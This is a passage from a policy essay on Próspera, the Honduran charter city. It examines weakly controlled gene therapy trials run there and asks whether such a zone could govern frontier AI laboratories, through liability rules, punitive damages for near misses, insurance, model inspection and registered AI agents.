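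The trial enrolled 43 people, according to the registry entry reproduced in MedPath's *Safety and Efficacy of an Injectable Follistatin Plasmid Gene Therapy in Humans*. All of them received the treatment, so there was no control group. Staff watched participants briefly after the injection, and participants could later report side effects through an online form. Three months later, the researchers measured their follistatin, muscle, fat and "epigenetic age", an estimate of biological age from chemical marks on DNA.

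By late 2023 Minicircle was charging $25,000 for the injection. *Bryan Johnson is being used as a human guinea pig* (Royle, 2023) reports that the company treated Johnson, a wealthy longevity enthusiast, for free because he would bring publicity. Minicircle claimed that its trial participants had become about 11 years younger by a genetic measure, but had not published the data. Royle quotes a physician who warned that such therapies "likely will kill someone by inducing cancer or liver failure".

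A trial like this could not have settled whether she was right. Even if none of the 43 people had a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent, by the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the number of people). Three months is also too short to detect most cancers. *Grip strength as a systems biomarker of aging*, a 2026 review, traces the better human evidence on follistatin gene therapy to early trials in people with muscle-wasting diseases, who have much more to gain than a healthy customer.

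Minicircle has since moved on to klotho, a protein linked to ageing and memory. Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, reports that the company opened a waiting list for the treatment before publishing results from its safety trial of about 24 people. Minicircle's founder, Mac Davis, had felt dizzy and noticed an altered sense of time after his own injection. The company plans to offer the treatment in Honduras, the Bahamas or Panama, so even this business may not need a charter city.

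Próspera's rules evidently allow rigorous trials but don't require them. Within six months of incorporating there, Unlimited Bio began selling a therapy that promotes blood vessel growth, Pharmaceutical Technology reports. It could move that fast partly because Russia had approved the therapy in 2011 for poor circulation in the legs. The company's next trial combines the therapy with follistatin in 12 healthy volunteers, without random assignment, according to DecenTrialz's *CALM-AF-AI*. Klothea Bio, from Miami, chose a stronger design for its klotho trial, with 21 volunteers, random assignment and a placebo.

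In July 2026 the zone gained a more established partner, a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA (not the American drug company Merck). La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026) describes an agreement to promote biotechnology projects in the zone. El Heraldo's *Próspera Biohub anuncia intención de Merck Life Science para impulsar biotecnología* (2026) calls it an "intention" and lists biomanufacturing and new therapies among its aims. Merck's life science business sells equipment and materials to laboratories, so it could profit from a cluster of biotechnology firms without testing a drug there. The deal makes Próspera more respectable but is poor evidence that the zone's treatments are safe.

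This shows that lenient rules attract companies from heavily regulated industries, even to a zone whose host country calls it illegal. An AI developer facing a strict limit at home might well follow them. But the rules of large markets still constrain these firms. Unlimited Bio's chief executive told Pharmaceutical Technology that he did not expect the FDA to approve such therapies based on human data from Próspera. A firm that wanted to sell them in the United States would therefore probably have to run new trials that the FDA would accept.

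The record provides much less evidence of how well Próspera's rules prevent harm, because it covers only a few dozen patients, followed briefly. Those patients also chose the treatment and would bear most of any harm themselves, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack would not have agreed to the risk.

### An accident too big to pay for

Próspera's liability rules could probably handle an injured patient's claim. If she proved $1 million in damages against a firm that had adopted no rulebook, the firm would owe her $3 million, which is also the most insurance the zone requires. The firm would therefore have good reason to avoid injuring her.

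Suppose that an AI laboratory in the zone has $200 million of its own and $1 billion of liability insurance. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its model causes $100 billion of damage, for example by helping attackers shut down several countries' power grids. On average, this risk costs society $100 million a year. But the laboratory and its insurer can pay at most $1.2 billion, so the risk costs them an average of only $1.2 million a year.

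The laboratory could halve the risk by testing its models for longer. This would be worth $50 million a year to society but only $600,000 to the laboratory and its insurer. If the extra tests cost $10 million a year, they would be worth the money to society, but the laboratory and its insurer, who decide whether to run them, would lose money on them.

Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof" because a court cannot make it pay more than it has. Ordinary insurance does not solve the problem. The insurer's share of the expected loss is $1 million a year, so it could cut the premium by at most about $500,000 in return for halving the risk. The insurer would pay the same amount whether an accident cost $1 billion or $100 billion.

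The incentive grows only in proportion to what the laboratory and its insurer can pay:

| Most they can pay | Their average cost per year | Worth to them of halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million (Próspera's highest required cover) | $3,000 | $1,500 |
| $1.2 billion | $1.2 million | $600,000 |
| $10 billion | $10 million | $5 million |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $50 million |

The laboratory's managers have other reasons to be careful. They could go to prison or be among the victims, and most would not want to hurt anyone. But they would have these reasons in any country, and the zone's insurance rules add almost nothing to them.

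### Charging for near misses

No court could collect the full damages after a catastrophe, so in 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts collect them earlier, as punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

Suppose the same weakness in the laboratory's models also causes a smaller accident every ten years on average, doing $10 million of damage. A catastrophe would cost $100 billion, which is $98.8 billion more than the laboratory and its insurer could pay. At a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, the expected unpaid cost is $98.8 million a year, or $988 million over the ten years between small accidents. If a court added $988 million to the damages for each small accident, the laboratory and its insurer would face roughly the full cost of the risk. Halving the frequency of both kinds of accident would then save them about $50 million a year. They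 would owe $998 million for a small accident, which they could just afford.

The calculation depends on several things going right:

- The insurance has to cover punitive damages, which many policies exclude. If it didn't, the laboratory's own $200 million would run out and it would be judgment-proof against the near miss too.
- The court has to estimate the chance of a disaster that has not happened. If its estimate is ten times too low, so is the extra award.
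- Small accidents have to come first, and from the same cause. A laboratory might also fix the failures that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe any less likely.

American courts would struggle to make such an award under current law. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in this example they are almost a hundred times the compensation. A zone that writes its own civil law could allow punitive damages this large, so it might be a good place to try Weil's idea. The zone would still need foreign courts to collect money held abroad, and some countries refuse to enforce punitive damages.

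### Larger cover

Weil also favours compulsory insurance, with the required amount increasing with a model's dangerous capabilities. A zone could easily write that rule, but insurers might not sell the cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that AI cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates. For catastrophes, it suggests other arrangements, including a mutual insurer owned by frontier developers, bonds whose buyers lose money if a disaster occurs, and government backstops.

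Nuclear power offers a model for the mutual. After a serious accident at any American reactor, the owners of all the others have to contribute to a pool of about $16 billion, which gives each owner a reason to worry about the others' safety. But the only AI laboratory in a zone would have no others there to share the cost with. The host country would be no better as a backstop, since $100 billion is more than twice Honduras's yearly output and about a hundred times that of St Kitts and Nevis.

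Who owns the insurer also matters. In Próspera, the developer's subsidiary sells a policy if nobody else will. A disclaimer from Próspera (2025) lists two Próspera insurance companies alongside the arbitration centre and the zone's financial regulator. It describes the regulator as a division of a company called North Bay GSP. The disclaimer does not by itself prove that one owner controls them all. But an insurer with ties to the zone's developer would be reluctant to drive away an important tenant, and might have too little capital to pay a large claim.

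### Who would inspect the model?

An insurer setting a premium and an official issuing a licence both need to know how dangerous a model is. To find out, an inspector needs chips to run the model on, experts in fields such as biological weapons and computer security, and access to the model before its developer adds safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that does this work, has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. Próspera takes about 1 per cent of a company's revenue in tax, so a laboratory would have to earn nearly $9 billion a year there for its tax to fund a similar institute.

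Próspera's business model discourages close oversight. The zone may not raise taxes above 7.5 per cent of its economic output, and Próspera's website explains that higher profits therefore require it to "minimize the number of bureaucrats we employ". That is sensible for a company registry, but it would leave few people, if any, to challenge a laboratory's claim that its model was safe.

The zone could instead hire one of the private organisations that already test models for developers. The laboratory would pay, but the zone would choose the testers and receive their report first. This is probably the most realistic option for a small jurisdiction. It needs only a few officials who can understand the results, though they would also have to be willing to act on them.

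Like the host government, the zone's authority would find it very hard to turn away a laboratory whose taxes it depended on. Credit rating agencies faced a milder version of this conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that created mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

The zone's newsletter, The Prosperity Press (2026), reports that the arbitration centre has ruled against a business affiliated with Próspera in at least one case. This suggests that the centre has some independence in contract disputes. But refusing a frontier laboratory would take much more independence, because the zone would lose its largest taxpayer to prevent an accident that might never happen.

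Próspera's developer has a stake in local land, but that would not do much to restrain a dangerous AI project either. The company would surely refuse a factory that might poison the beach, but a cyberattack on a foreign power grid would not lower land prices on Roatán unless foreign governments retaliated against the zone.

### What a small zone could test

Próspera has begun an experiment with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, but it does not concern the safety of frontier models. The zone announced in The Prosperity Press' *May in Próspera* (2026) that it was exploring a "sandbox" where agents could set up companies, pay taxes and gradually gain more legal standing. According to Próspera's *A jurisdiction for AI agents*, an agent can already register a company there if it passes the same checks on identity, sanctions and ownership as a human applicant.

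The experiment could make the judgment-proof problem worse. The law now holds an agent's owner responsible for what the agent does, as the Casualty Actuarial Society explains. If the agent acts through a company with only a few hundred dollars, an injured customer may have nobody else to sue. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) argues the opposite, that a registered company would put an agent's money and computing power where courts can seize them, but this works only if the company has assets. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, would therefore require fully registered agents to post a bond.

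A zone's officials could learn a lot about such questions within a few years. Thousands of agents would make contracts, some of which would go wrong, and officials could see whether the bonds were large enough. Other governments could then copy the rules that worked.

Rules against catastrophes are much harder to test this way. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year, a zone has a 97 per cent chance of getting through 30 years without one. Better rules that halved the annual risk would raise that to 98.5 per cent. Even much worse rules, with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster each year, would leave a 74 per cent chance. After 30 years without a disaster, other countries would therefore still have little evidence on whether to copy the zone's rules.

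A failed experiment with frontier AI would also harm people outside the zone, whereas Shenzhen would have borne most of the loss if its land auctions had gone badly.

### Large states compete too

Defenders of enclaves can fairly reply that large states have the same weaknesses. Few governments could inspect a frontier model thoroughly, and most of those that could are trying to attract AI companies with land, electricity and money.

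An enclave can weaken rules elsewhere simply by being available, or by letting lobbyists threaten that activity will move there. In July 2026, for example, it emerged that Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, might create a new kind of company run by an AI agent. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* reports that the official who would run the programme wrote the plan with the founder of the firm building it. The two warned in Fortune (2026) that without such a programme the activity "will migrate offshore".

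But Delaware's plan is more cautious than this suggests. Companies would have to hold capital against their liabilities, and officials could shut a system down. Norm Ai (2026) adds that the programme excludes banking and would end after 30 months unless legislators renewed it. Consumer protection and criminal law would still apply, and American prosecutors could enforce them.

Large states also have more to lose. Suppose the $100 billion accident hurt every country in proportion to the size of its economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so it would lose about $25 billion, and halving the risk would be worth $12.5 million a year to it. St Kitts and Nevis would lose less than $1 million, so halving the risk would be worth less than $500 a year. Even if the American government inspects AI companies badly, it has a strong reason to improve, while a small host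 has almost none unless other countries supply one. But if the United States considered only its own losses, it would ignore three quarters of the damage and reject some precautions that are well worth their cost to the world.
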